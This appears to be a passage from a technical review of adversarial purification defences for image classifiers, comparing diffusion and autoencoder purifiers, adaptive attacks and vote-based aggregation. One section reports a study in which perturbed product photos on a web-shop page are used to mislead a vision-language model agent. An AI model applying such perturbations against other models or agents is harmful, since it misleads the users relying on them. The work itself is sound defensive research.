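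| Purifier | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | ImageNet, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78% | 81.66% | 80.85% |
| MAEP | 92.30% | 73.67% | 77.97% |
| DISCO | 89.26% | 69.78% | 77.54% |
| DiffPure | 88.15% | 61.98% | 70.01% |

DiffPure lowered accuracy by about 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100, while MAEP lowered it by 2.5 and 8 points. CIFAR-100 classes such as maple and oak look more alike than CIFAR-10 classes such as ship and horse, so smaller errors in the reconstruction can change the classifier's answer.

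A result from Chen and Lu makes DiffPure's 20-point loss less certain. When they purified CIFAR-100 pictures with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 81.00%, almost as high as without a purifier. A model trained on a different dataset should lower accuracy more, so the two tests may have differed in some other way, such as the amount of noise. Robust accuracy was also lower with the CIFAR-10 model, which would fit weaker purification.

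The ImageNet column has a similar problem. Chen and Lu took DiffPure's 70.01% from earlier work, which may have used a weaker classifier than the one that scored 80.85% undefended. If that weaker classifier scored about 76% undefended, DiffPure lowered accuracy by about 6 points, not 11.

### Purifiers that learn to undo attacks

DISCO and MAEP keep more clean accuracy than DiffPure in these tests. DISCO's training minimises the absolute difference between the purified version of an attacked picture and its clean original. MAEP, which Chen and Lu developed, adds a second task during training. It hides half of the attacked picture in small patches, and the network has to fill these in as well as clean the visible patches. After training, MAEP receives the whole picture.

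This training can lower accuracy on clean pictures even without blur. A network that has learned to subtract perturbations from attacked pictures may subtract a similar pattern from a clean picture, which has no perturbation to remove. Chen and Lu simulated this by subtracting perturbations from clean CIFAR-10 pictures and classifying the results with a ResNet-18. Accuracy fell from 95.16% to 89.94%, a loss of about 5 points, which is close to DISCO's actual loss on clean CIFAR-10 pictures.

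DISCO's results on CIFAR-100 support this explanation, since accuracy was higher on attacked pictures than on clean ones. But the attacks in these tests didn't take the purifier into account, so the results don't measure how well DISCO or MAEP would withstand an adaptive attack.

Chen and Lu attribute much of the extra accuracy lost with diffusion models to a difference in training. Classifiers are usually trained on pictures that have been recoloured, rotated or otherwise altered, so they can recognise objects despite such changes. Diffusion models are normally trained on unaltered pictures and tend to make unusual inputs look more like them. To test this explanation, Chen and Lu recoloured ImageNet pictures to match the colours of 20 other pictures. Accuracy fell about twice as far with the diffusion purifiers as with MAEP. An ordinary test set can therefore understate how much accuracy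 a diffusion purifier would lose on everyday photographs, because the test pictures resemble the training data more closely.

### Adding more noise without losing the image

NADD starts with much more noise than DiffPure but is designed to keep the reconstruction close to the input. On CIFAR-10, its noise has a standard deviation of σ = 16, nearly 50 times the roughly 0.34 that DiffPure uses at t* = 0.1 on the same scale.

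Noise this strong would normally erase the picture. NADD prevents this by mixing the original input back in as it denoises. Rearranged, the update is

new image = (1 − w) × denoised image + w × target.

The target is the input plus a small random shift. Nguyen and colleagues want the result to lie in a ring around the input, close enough to keep its class but far enough not to copy the perturbation.

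In the CIFAR-10 settings, w stays above about 0.85 throughout the correction. Each corrected step therefore keeps less than about 15% of the denoised image and takes the rest from the target, so almost none of the starting noise should remain after a few steps. This may explain why clean accuracy hardly changed when Nguyen and colleagues varied the starting noise from 0.5 to 32.

NADD still has to trade clean accuracy against protection, but the balance depends more on when the correction stops than on the starting noise. The random shift averages only about 2 brightness steps per colour value, so the target still contains most of an attacker's perturbation. If the correction runs to the end, the perturbation returns and robust accuracy falls almost to zero. If it stops earlier, the diffusion model has more of the image to fill in, and clean accuracy falls.

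On CIFAR-10, NADD's clean accuracy was 90.22% with WideResNet-28-10. Nguyen and colleagues list DiffPure at 90.07%. This 0.15-point gap is too small to matter, since their figure for DiffPure is itself about a point higher than the one from Nie and colleagues' own test. With a longer correction, which Nguyen and colleagues used against a different type of attack, NADD reached 93.26% and DiffPure 91.41%.

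The gap is larger on ImageNet, where NADD scored 76.23% and DiffPure 71.48%. NADD used σ = 2 there, so this score doesn't show how accurate it would be with the much stronger noise used on CIFAR-10. The classifiers may also have differed, because Nguyen and colleagues took the scores for earlier purifiers from other papers. NADD's score is slightly higher than the 76.1% an ordinary ResNet-50 scored without a purifier, which a more accurate version of the classifier would explain. Compared with Chen and Lu's 80.85%, NADD would lose about 4.6 points of clean accuracy.

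NADD is also faster. It purifies an ImageNet picture in about 1.1 seconds on one H100 graphics processor, compared with 4.1 seconds for DiffPure.

### Is blur or invented detail to blame?

Most reconstructions contain both blur and noise, so accuracy on them doesn't show how much of the loss comes from blur. A more direct test would estimate the blur kernel that best turns the originals into their reconstructions, as Bredell and colleagues did for their training loss. Classifying the originals after blurring them with that kernel would show roughly how much the blur alone lowers accuracy. Any further loss on the reconstructions would come from invented detail and other noise. Because a purifier's blur varies across the image, the kernel would have to vary too.

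Chen and Lu measured the pixel error of several purifiers on clean ImageNet pictures, which allows a rougher comparison. The table again converts PSNR into a typical pixel error.

| Purifier | PSNR | Typical pixel error | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAEP | 34.80 | 5 | 77.97% |
| DDA | 25.51 | 14 | 77.92% |
| DiffPure | 25.50 | 14 | 70.01% |

In Chen and Lu's examples, MAEP slightly smooths the picture, while DiffPure visibly changes the textures of a kiwi, a piece of bread and a strawberry. This suggests that invented detail lowers accuracy more than mild blur does, but DiffPure also changes the pixels about three times as much.

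DDA, another diffusion method, is a closer comparison because its pixel error is almost identical to DiffPure's. It uses a low-pass filter to keep its output's coarse structure close to the input's, but it still changes the texture. DDA lowered clean accuracy by only about 3 points, compared with 6 to 11 for DiffPure, depending on which classifier produced DiffPure's score. Errors that leave the coarse structure intact therefore seem to do less harm than equally large errors that change it. But DDA's accuracy under attack was only 1.37%, so it evidently preserved the perturbation too.

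## Can training make classifier and purifier fit each other?

Training can only partly fit a classifier and a purifier to each other. The classifier can learn to handle purified images, and the purifier can learn to keep the details that the classifier uses. Both approaches recover some accuracy, often more on attacked images than on clean ones. The methods below give the classifier one purified copy of each image, so any improvement comes from a better match between the two networks.

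### Training the classifier on reconstructions

The most direct remedy is to train the classifier on the purifier's output, much as Vasiljevic and colleagues trained VGG-16 on images with ordinary blur. The training images then have the same missing texture and artefacts as the images the classifier receives in use.

In *Adversarial Defense Through High Frequency Loss Variational Autoencoder Decoder and Bayesian Update*, He and Singhal trained twelve classifiers of different designs on the reconstructions from one VAE. A random selection of the twelve votes on each reconstruction, and a final step combines the vote with the original classifier's answer. The whole system scored about 91% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. Voting added 3 to 5 points to the average accuracy of the individual classifiers, so one retrained classifier would score roughly 86 to 88% if the gain was the same on clean pictures.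 The original classifiers were smaller networks, so comparing them with the twelve wouldn't show how much the retraining helped.

A classifier trained this way fits one purifier and may need retraining for a new one. An attacker can also easily target the two together. He and Singhal did this by joining the VAE to each classifier and computing gradients through the combined network. The attack made their defence and two older ones, Defense-VAE and Defense-GAN, less accurate, although theirs kept an average lead of about 5 points on CIFAR-10.

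Retraining may also change which kind of reconstruction works best. A diffusion model can estimate the clean image in one step instead of many, using a formula that Park, Park and colleagues, in *Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion*, give as

E[x | y] = y + σ² ∇ log p(y).

Here y is the noisy image, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the last term, which the diffusion model estimates, points towards more probable images. The result is the conditional mean, which is blurred, whereas denoising in many steps gives a sharp image whose details may be wrong.

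Suppose a noisy picture leaves an 80% chance that the original showed a dog and a 20% chance that it showed a cat. A many-step purifier that samples images with these probabilities returns the right animal 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A one-step denoiser instead returns the average of the possible originals, a blurred mixture that is mostly dog. A classifier trained on such mixtures can always answer "dog" and be right 80% of the time, but one trained only on sharp pictures might not recognise the mixture at all. One-step denoising therefore has the most to gain from retraining the classifier.

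A comparison of two diffusion purifiers fits this argument. ScoreOpt, which repeats the one-step estimate a few times, reaches 93.75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, while DiffPure reaches 89.02% with the same architecture. In timing tests by Park and colleagues, ScoreOpt took 0.51 seconds per picture and DiffPure took 5.27. But the two purifiers differ in more than the number of steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of averaging.

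### More varied training and stronger blur

A classifier may not need to train on the purifier's output if its ordinary training is varied enough. The evidence comes from Liu, Yang and colleagues' (2024) *ZeroPur*, a defence that uses blur as a guide and has no generative model. They observed that blurring an attacked picture moves its features inside the classifier roughly towards those of the clean original.

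ZeroPur first makes a blurred copy of the input and compares the classifier's features for the two. It changes the input's pixels slightly to make the features more alike, blurs the new version, and repeats this ten times. It then goes back to the original input and takes 50 steps in the direction that the first stage found, with a penalty if the classifier's features move too far from those of the input. The classifier receives the resulting slightly adjusted picture rather than a blurred one. This picture can differ from the input by at most 1.25 times the attacker's limit, or 10 brightness steps per colour value when the attacker is allowed 8.

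A strong blur removes more of the perturbation, but it is a useful guide only if the classifier can still recognise the blurred copy. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers with three recipes, none of which includes blur. The plain recipe leaves the training pictures unaltered, the basic one crops and mirrors them, and the strong one also changes their colours and brightness. The table gives accuracy on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 pictures after purification. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, aimed here only at the classifier.

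| Classifier | Blur used as guide | Plain: clean / attacked | Basic: clean / attacked | Strong: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | σ = 0.6 | 83.57% / 38.82% | 91.64% / 65.43% | 90.72% / 64.92% |
| ResNet-18 | σ = 1.2 | 83.63% / 26.20% | 92.56% / 69.62% | 90.05% / 83.84% |
| ResNet-18 | σ = 1.8 | 83.69% / 20.45% | 92.36% / 60.67% | 90.79% / 67.89% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | σ = 0.6 | 91.09% / 53.21% | 90.02% / 58.31% | 90.68% / 73.79% |
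| WideResNet-28-10 | σ = 1.2 | 91.14% / 27.97% | 91.81% / 68.80% | 85.02% / 82.76% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | σ = 1.8 | 51.26% / 26.82% | 35.95% / 59.91% | 80.27% / 78.82% |

Raising σ from 0.6 to 1.2 lowered accuracy under attack for the plainly trained classifiers and raised it for the others, most for the ResNet-18 with strong training. At σ = 1.8, the WideResNet with basic training classified 36% of the clean pictures correctly, while the one with strong training classified 80% correctly. This agrees with the tests by Yin and colleagues, in which AutoAugment helped.

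This tolerance doesn't extend to every kind of smoothing. For the guide, Liu and colleagues also used a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. With a filter five pixels wide, the ResNet-18's accuracy under attack was 44.63% after strong training and 64.81% after basic training. For the WideResNet, the figures were 50.49% and 58.41%. A purifier's blur isn't Gaussian either, so strong training could help less with reconstructions than the table suggests.

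Strong training also lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Without purification, the WideResNet scored 93.83% after basic training and 91.10% after strong training. Purification with σ = 1.2 lowered these scores to 91.81% and 85.02%. On CIFAR-100, purification lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with basic training from 71.58% to 52.45%, so ZeroPur, like the generative purifiers, has difficulty with many similar classes.

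ZeroPur's guided steps give higher accuracy than blurring alone. When Liu and colleagues only blurred the pictures, the ResNet-18 scored 76.35% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 29.93% on attacked ones. With ZeroPur, the same classifier scored 92.56% and 69.62%.

An attacker who knows the classifier also knows most of ZeroPur, since the purification steps use the classifier's own gradients. Liu and colleagues tested BPDA, an adaptive attack that runs the purifier normally but computes gradients as if the purifier had left the picture unchanged. With basic training, accuracy fell to about 34% for the WideResNet and 40% for the ResNet-18, while with strong training both stayed near 70%. The classifier's training therefore mattered more under this attack than under AutoAttack. BPDA's gradients are only approximate, though, and an attack that computes exact gradients through the purification steps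 might lower accuracy further.

### Losses that compare edges or features

On the purifier's side, a different training loss can preserve more of the detail that classifiers use. He and Singhal added a loss for edges to their VAE. It passes greyscale versions of the original and the reconstruction through an edge filter, the Laplacian of Gaussian, and measures the squared difference between the results. The filter smooths the picture and then responds where brightness changes abruptly. Its response to stripes of frequency f is proportional to

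f² exp(−2π²σ²f²).

The factor f² suppresses coarse patterns, and the exponential suppresses the finest ones. With σ = 1, for example, the added loss weights an error in stripes that repeat every four pixels about 5 times as heavily as an equal error in ten-pixel stripes, and about 2,000 times as heavily as one in fifty-pixel stripes. Ordinary squared error weights all three equally.

Across four types of attack, the VAE with the edge loss returned pictures closer to the clean originals than the same VAE without it, except under one attack at very high strength. The distance is based on squared pixel differences, so the edge loss seems to have helped the VAE learn real detail, not just sharper edges in the wrong places. He and Singhal compare the two versions by this distance instead of by classification accuracy, so the system's 91% accuracy on clean pictures doesn't show how much the edge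 loss contributed.

Another approach compares the features that a network extracts from the two pictures. Suppose a classifier's score is the sum of n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of size m. If every value is off by ε in the direction that hurts most, the score changes by εmn. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the typical change is only εm√n. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, n is 150,528, so the harmful pattern changes the score about 390 times as much as the random one. Both patterns give the same pixel loss, but a loss on features can differ between them.

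Liao and colleagues introduced a purifier of this kind in 2018, the high-level representation guided denoiser. *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2023) describes its training as comparing features from inner layers of the classifier it protects. This ties the purifier to that classifier. Training on feature losses can also lose fine detail and, as in the VAE tests on faces, leave large pixel errors.

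IMPure, a 2023 purifier, combines a pixel loss with a feature loss. It takes the features from a separate VGG-19 network so that it can serve several classifiers. IMPure divides the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and rebuilds each group of patches mainly from the other groups, after adding noise to the information it hides. This makes it harder for the network to copy a perturbation from a patch into its replacement. During training, IMPure also mixes some of the attacked picture back into the purified one before comparing features. This trains the network to produce pictures that remain recognisable even when part of the attack survives.

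The table compares IMPure with three other purifiers on pictures that the classifier, Inception V3, had labelled correctly before any attack. PGD is the repeated gradient attack described at the start, and MD-FGSM is a variant that was harder to defend against. Both attacks could change each colour value by up to 16 steps.

| Purifier | Clean | PGD | MD-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recon | 94.02% | 60.84% | 43.24% |
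| ComDefend | 89.44% | 38.78% | 2.84% |
| IMPure | 87.30% | 75.00% | 58.52% |
| Wavelet denoising and super-resolution | 84.84% | 42.40% | 20.44% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker results of ComDefend and the wavelet method to their use of pixel losses alone. But IMPure still lowers clean accuracy by almost 13 points. When the researchers added early VGG layers to the loss, clean accuracy improved but IMPure became weaker against the three hardest attacks, so they used only the later layers.

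These robust accuracies are optimistic because the attacker knew the classifier but not the purifier, and the training set contained examples of all the attacks in the table. After a shorter training run without MD-FGSM examples, the ResNet classifier's accuracy under that attack was 47.46%, about 10 points below its main result. A purifier trained on features could also be easier to fool if the attacker knows it, because the attacker can then compute gradients through the purifier and classifier together.

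### Super-resolution before diffusion

PuriFlow, a method by Park and colleagues, improves a diffusion purifier without retraining anything. It first passes the picture through a super-resolution network, which doubles the picture's width and height and fills in plausible detail. It then shrinks the result to the original size and purifies it with diffusion.

The benefit may come from the super-resolution network's earlier training. Such networks commonly learn to match sharp pictures in VGG features as well as pixels. Park and colleagues found that super-resolution brought the early-layer VGG features of attacked pictures closer to those of the clean originals. Diffusion alone did this poorly, even with more noise, but restored later-layer features better. Combining the two helped in both early and later layers.

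The next table gives clean and robust accuracy with and without this step. The CIFAR-10 tests used a WideResNet-28-10, and the ImageNet tests used a ResNet-50. "Averaged" means the attack averages its gradients over several random purifications. DiffAttack is designed to attack diffusion purifiers.

| Images and purifier | Attack | Diffusion alone: clean / robust | PuriFlow: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
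| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | Averaged BPDA | 89.02% / 81.40% | 90.06% / 83.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ScoreOpt | Averaged BPDA | 93.75% / 88.08% | 94.14% / 91.01% |
| CIFAR-10, ScoreOpt | Averaged PGD | 93.75% / 59.37% | 94.14% / 60.76% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure | AutoAttack | 67.79% / 40.93% | 71.68% / 52.92% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure | DiffAttack | 67.79% / 28.13% | 71.68% / 43.75% |

The gain of almost 4 points in clean accuracy on ImageNet probably comes from adding less noise, not from super-resolution. PuriFlow used a diffusion time of 0.13 instead of 0.15, which lowers the noise from about 66 to 57 brightness steps. In a test that used the same, much weaker noise with and without super-resolution, super-resolution slightly lowered clean accuracy, from 74.52% to 74.00%. Under an attack on the classifier alone, it raised accuracy from 38.37% to 49.92%. Super-resolution seems to remove some of the perturbation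 before diffusion, so the diffusion model can use less noise and has less missing detail to fill in.

Enlarging the picture eightfold with super-resolution gave lower accuracy than doubling it. Repeating the step up to three times lowered clean accuracy, while the gain under attack levelled off. One application takes only about a hundredth of a second per picture, but it adds another network for an attacker to exploit. The gain on CIFAR-10 shrinks to about 1.4 points under averaged PGD, which follows gradients through the whole defence.

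### Training the VAE and the classifier together

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis*, trained the purifier and classifier as one model. A small classification layer predicts the class from the same code that the decoder uses to rebuild the picture. The training loss adds the classification error to the usual VAE loss. This is meant to make a code labelled "cat" also decode to a picture of a cat.

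To purify an image, the program adjusts its pixels in small steps so that the VAE reconstructs it better and its code becomes more probable. It makes 16 attempts from different random starts and keeps the one with the best score. The classification layer then takes the code of the adjusted image as input. The decoder's blurred reconstruction only guides the adjustment and never reaches the classifier.

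A short argument shows why agreement between decoder and classifier should expose an attack. Let τ be the distance that a picture can change without a person assigning it to another class, and let κ be the distance between the clean picture and its reconstruction, with κ smaller than τ. Suppose an attack of size at most (τ − κ)/2 changes the model's answer. If decoder and classifier agree perfectly, the reconstruction now shows the wrong class, so it lies more than τ from the clean picture. Its distance from the attacked picture must then be greater than

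τ − (τ − κ)/2 = (τ + κ)/2,

which is larger than κ. The attack has made the reconstruction error abnormally large, and the program can undo the attack by reducing that error.

The argument also shows how blur weakens the defence. With τ = 60 and κ = 20, the argument covers attacks up to size 20, but if a blurrier decoder raises κ to 40, it covers attacks only up to size 10. These limits are not guarantees for the trained model, because real decoders and classifiers don't agree perfectly.

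The table gives results for several datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the CelebA task is to classify faces by gender. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps.

| Test set | Clean, without purification | Clean, with purification | Clean cost (points) | Robust accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 128 pixels wide | 97.78% | 96.81% | 1.0 | 74.02% |
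| CelebA, 64 pixels wide | 97.86% | 95.36% | 2.5 | 73.77% |
| SVHN | 95.27% | 86.29% | 9.0 | 64.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.82% | 85.12% | 9.7 | 57.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.37% | 42.96% | 29.4 | 16.87% |

The loss on CIFAR-100 is even larger than DiffPure's. Yang and colleagues point out that CIFAR-100 has only 500 training pictures per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so the VAE can't learn each class as well.

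Training with both a reconstruction loss and a classification loss isn't enough by itself. Yang and colleagues tested a plain autoencoder with a classification layer on CIFAR-10, using a smaller network. After purification, it scored 87.80% on clean pictures but 0.70% under the BPDA attack. A VAE of the same size scored 47.43% under BPDA, but its clean accuracy was about 10 points lower, at 77.97%. The VAE's random codes and divergence penalty probably force nearby codes to have similar meanings, which makes the decoder and classifier agree more often.

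The method needs a new model for each task, and classification takes roughly a hundred times as long. Accuracy on unattacked images falls partly because the purifier alters them too. Yang and colleagues suggest purifying only when the reconstruction changes a lot between the input and its purified version. An attacker could then try to fool this check as well as the classifier by keeping that change small.

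### Classifying through the decoder

The last approach leaves the damaged picture alone and searches for a code that explains it. Joppich, Dorn and colleagues (2021), in *Classification and Uncertainty Quantification of Corrupted Data Using Supervised Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder on undamaged pictures from MNIST, and another on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The code has ten numbers, one per class, and the largest number gives the predicted class. They then modelled a damaged picture d as

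d = m C g(h) + n,

where h is the code, g the decoder, C the blur, m a mask that hides part of the picture, and n random noise. The program looks for codes that are probable in themselves and whose decoded pictures, after the same blur and masking, resemble d.

For example, a blurred edge might have the values 0, 33, 67, 100. An ordinary encoder receives these unfamiliar values directly. The program instead takes a sharp edge from the decoder and blurs it with the known kernel, and the result matches the input. The program never has to sharpen the input, and neither network needs to be trained on blur.

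On MNIST, the ordinary encoder scored 98.6% on undamaged digits but failed badly when they were blurred with a kernel seven pixels wide. The same blur had only a minor effect on classification through the decoder. The method's advantage was less consistent for noise. At the lowest of three noise levels, it scored 86.2%, while an alternative that averages over random versions of a network scored 91.5%. At the highest level, the two were almost equal, at 58.0% and 57.0%.

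Joppich and colleagues tested blur, masking and random noise but not adversarial perturbations, which the random noise in their formula models poorly. The method also requires the blur kernel, which a researcher knows when blurring a digit on purpose. A purifier has no single kernel, so the program would need a model of the purifier in place of C. A code of ten numbers is also far too small to describe a detailed photograph, and a larger one would slow the search and let more wrong explanations fit the picture.

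## What does combining several reconstructions repair?

Combining the classifier's outputs on several reconstructions removes errors that vary between them. It doesn't remove errors they all share, and a purifier's blur is mostly shared. In a test on photographs containing text, classifying a single reconstruction lowered clean accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, while a vote over 20 reconstructions from the same purifier lowered it by 4.0. When the program shrank each photograph before purifying it, a vote over eight reconstructions still lowered accuracy by 35.7 points.

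### Three aggregation rules

Let r₁ to r_N be the draws. The classifier gives class c the logit z_c(rᵢ) and the probability p_c(rᵢ) on draw i. Each of the three standard rules scores every class and predicts the one with the highest score.

| Rule | Score of class c |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | The number of draws on which c has the highest logit |
| Logit averaging | (1/N) Σ z_c(rᵢ) |
| Probability averaging | (1/N) Σ p_c(rᵢ) |

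The rules can give different labels for the same draws. Suppose the only classes are "dog" and "cat", and the dog's logit is 1 higher than the cat's on two draws and 3 lower on a third. The majority vote is "dog". The probabilities of "dog" are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.05, which average 0.503, so probability averaging also gives "dog". The average logit difference is −0.33, so logit averaging gives "cat".

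Voting discards the classifier's confidence. When probabilities are averaged, one of N reconstructions can move the average by at most 1/N. Logits have no upper limit, so when they are averaged, a single extreme reconstruction can decide the result. This helps if that reconstruction is the best one and hurts if it is a failed one. CARSO uses a fourth rule, based on a double exponential of the logits.

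### Why combine outputs instead of pixels?

Averaging the draws into one image before classification would blur the image again. As the number of draws grows, the average approaches the conditional mean, which is the same blurred image that a decoder trained with squared error learns to produce. A classifier given the sharp draws separately can recognise the dog in each, even if the dog's outline shifts slightly between draws.

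Results for DDA, the diffusion purifier that keeps its output's coarse structure close to the input's, also favour combining outputs. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) designed it in *Back to the Source* for ordinary image damage rather than attacks. DDA makes one purified copy of each input and averages the classifier's probabilities for the input and the copy. Gao and colleagues also tried merging the two images pixel by pixel, with weights based on the classifier's confidence in each. The table gives the average accuracy over the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

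| Classifier | Damaged image | Purified copy | Merged pixels | Averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 29.7% |
| Swin-T | 33.1% | 34.6% | 38.2% | 40.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3% | 39.3% | 42.8% | 44.2% |
| Swin-B | 40.5% | 38.6% | 44.0% | 44.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 45.6% | 42.8% | 48.0% | 49.4% |

Averaging the probabilities was more accurate than merging the pixels for all five classifiers. ResNet-50 was less accurate on the merged image than on the purified copy alone. But merging also puts some of the original damage back into the image, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging several draws.

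The averaged probabilities were also more accurate than either image alone every time. Swin-T was right about a third of the time on either image and 40% of the time with the two combined. The classifier often fails on one image and not the other because one contains the original damage and the other contains invented detail. Several draws from one purifier have more faults in common than these two images do.

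### How much averaging can remove

A short derivation shows how much these common faults matter. Consider the gap between the logit of the right class and that of its strongest rival. Suppose reconstruction changes this gap by a random error of variance v, and the errors on any two draws have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging N draws involves N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, so the variance of the average error is

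(1/N²) [Nv + N(N − 1)ρv] = ρv + (1 − ρ)v/N.

Only the second term shrinks as N grows. Eight draws reduce the variance to 13% of v if ρ = 0, but only to 56% if ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.5, no number of draws can bring it below 50%.

The draws can be correlated even though the purifier uses new random numbers each time, because they all come from the same image. A photo of a dog with fine fur may lose more detail than a photo of a smooth white car, and it loses that detail in every draw. Across a test set, these differences between images appear as correlation between draws.

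Blur may also narrow the gap by a similar amount on every image. Averaging doesn't reduce this part of the error, because it isn't random and adds nothing to the variance.

### When a vote makes things worse

Voting can even increase the harm from a shared error. Suppose there are two classes and nine independent draws, each of which leads to the right answer with probability p. The vote is right if at least five draws are, which has the probability

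Σ C(9, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k draws out of nine. At p = 0.6, this gives 73%. At p = 0.4, it gives 27%. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of draws.

| Draws | p = 0.8 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 65% | 35% |
| 9 | 98% | 73% | 27% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 83% | 17% |
| 41 | over 99.9% | 90% | 10% |

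If blur lowers p from 0.6 to 0.4, accuracy falls by 20 points with a single draw and by 47 points with a vote over nine draws. When p is 0.4, adding more draws makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

The effect on a whole test set depends on how the errors are spread over the images, as these four imaginary test sets illustrate.

| Test set | One draw | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6 on every image | 60% | 73% |
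| p = 0.8 on half, p = 0.4 on the other half | 60% | 62% |
| Always right on 60%, always wrong on 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Always right on 20%, p = 0.4 on 80% | 52% | 41% |

To predict a vote's accuracy from a single-draw accuracy of 60%, we therefore also need to know how often draws of the same image disagree, and which answer is more common when they do.

This argument comes from a simplified model, not from experiments. With more than two classes, the right one can win with fewer than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread over several classes. Blur may make that less likely, given the bias towards a few categories that Geirhos and colleagues found.

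The dog-and-cat example from one-step denoising also shows the limit of voting. There, the original showed a dog with probability 80%, and one sampled image showed the correct animal 68% of the time. A vote over nine such samples gives "dog" 98% of the time and is correct 79% of the time. More samples can raise accuracy only to 80%, because the noise has hidden the details needed to settle the remaining cases. A purifier that adds fresh noise for each draw may do somewhat better, since the noise then hides different details each time.

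### AgenticPure: text and web pages

The most direct evidence comes from a vision-language model rather than an ordinary classifier. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) put several purifiers in front of Qwen3-VL-8B. Their test protocol, AgenticPure, has two tasks. In TextVQA, the model answers questions about photographs that contain text. In the web shop, it picks a requested product from the five shown on a 960×540-pixel page.

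The main purifier is Divide-and-Conquer (DC), a diffusion method that adds more noise to the regions the classifier relies on most. Its diffusion model only accepts images of 256 by 256 pixels, so Lin and colleagues handled larger images in two ways. DC-4 and DC-200 cut the image into overlapping tiles, purify each tile and blend the results. DC-4 denoises in four steps and DC-200 in 200. DC-R also takes four steps but first shrinks the whole image to 256 by 256, as DC's original software does.

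The table shows how much accuracy is lost on clean TextVQA images, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. Lin and colleagues chose the settings using the 250 development questions and kept the held-out questions for a final check.

| Purifier | Image handling | Rule | Development | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | Tiles | Mean score of 4 draws | 10.8 (6.9 to 14.9) | – |
| DC-4 | Tiles | Vote over 20 draws | 4.0 (0.5 to 7.6) | 5.9 (4.0 to 7.9) |
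| DC-200 | Tiles | Mean score of 4 draws | 11.4 (7.7 to 15.3) | 11.4 (7.8 to 15.1) |
| DC-R | Shrinks the image | Vote over 8 draws | 35.7 (29.5 to 42.0) | 41.5 (38.3 to 44.6) |

The "mean score" is the average of four separately marked answers, so it estimates the accuracy of a single draw, not of a combined answer. The first two rows therefore compare one draw with a vote over 20. The accuracy loss fell from 10.8 to 4.0 points, which suggests that more than half of the single-draw loss came from errors that varied between draws. Because the rule and the number of draws both changed, the result doesn't show how much accuracy a smaller vote would have recovered.

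The 4.0 is also slightly optimistic. For each purifier and task, Lin and colleagues chose the rule with the highest clean accuracy on the development questions, and that rule may have scored highest there partly by luck. The held-out figure of 5.9 doesn't have this problem.

DC-R fits the argument about shared errors. It shrinks the image before any random step, so every draw loses the same letter strokes. A web page shrinks to about a quarter of its width, which makes a vertical stroke three pixels wide narrower than one pixel. Voting over eight draws was the best rule for DC-R on the development questions, but accuracy still fell by 35.7 points. Some of that drop may come from the noise, which damages small letters more than large ones.

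The web shop comparison is cleaner because Lin and colleagues averaged the logits of four draws for both purifiers. Accuracy fell by 3.0 points with DC-4 and 16.5 with DC-R, so neither the combining rule nor the number of draws can explain the difference.

Purifying in tiles didn't work equally well for every model. With the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DC-R lowered the TextVQA score by 58.8 points, 32.3 more than DC-4, which therefore lowered it by about 26.5.

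Lin and colleagues also used a simpler diffusion purifier, with one fixed noise level, to find which part of the image the accuracy loss comes from. Purifying only the tiles with the relevant text lowered accuracy about as much as purifying the whole photograph, while purifying everything else had no measurable effect.

In the web shop attacks, the attacker altered the photo of one wrong product by up to 64 brightness steps, which is clearly visible. The next table compares DC-4 with JPEG compression at quality 60, since both lowered performance on clean images by 3.0 points. DC-4+ is a version of DC-4 that adds more noise outside the regions the model relies on.

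| Defence | Clean cost (points) | Attacker doesn't know the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4+ | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

These accuracies come from 60 pages, and those in the last column are upper limits because a longer attack could succeed more often. The diffusion purifiers all used the same rule and the same four draws, so the table doesn't show how much of the protection came from combining draws. The extra noise inside DC's selected regions seems to have contributed little. Without it, DC-4 scored 84.2% against the attacker who didn't know the defence, which is close enough to its score with the noise that the difference could be chance.

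### Blur and noise in the input

Tests on damaged photographs show the same contrast between blur and noise. In *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) average the classifier's probabilities over ten purified copies of each image. To make each copy, they add fresh noise with a standard deviation of about 64 brightness steps, and a network trained on noisy images then removes it step by step.

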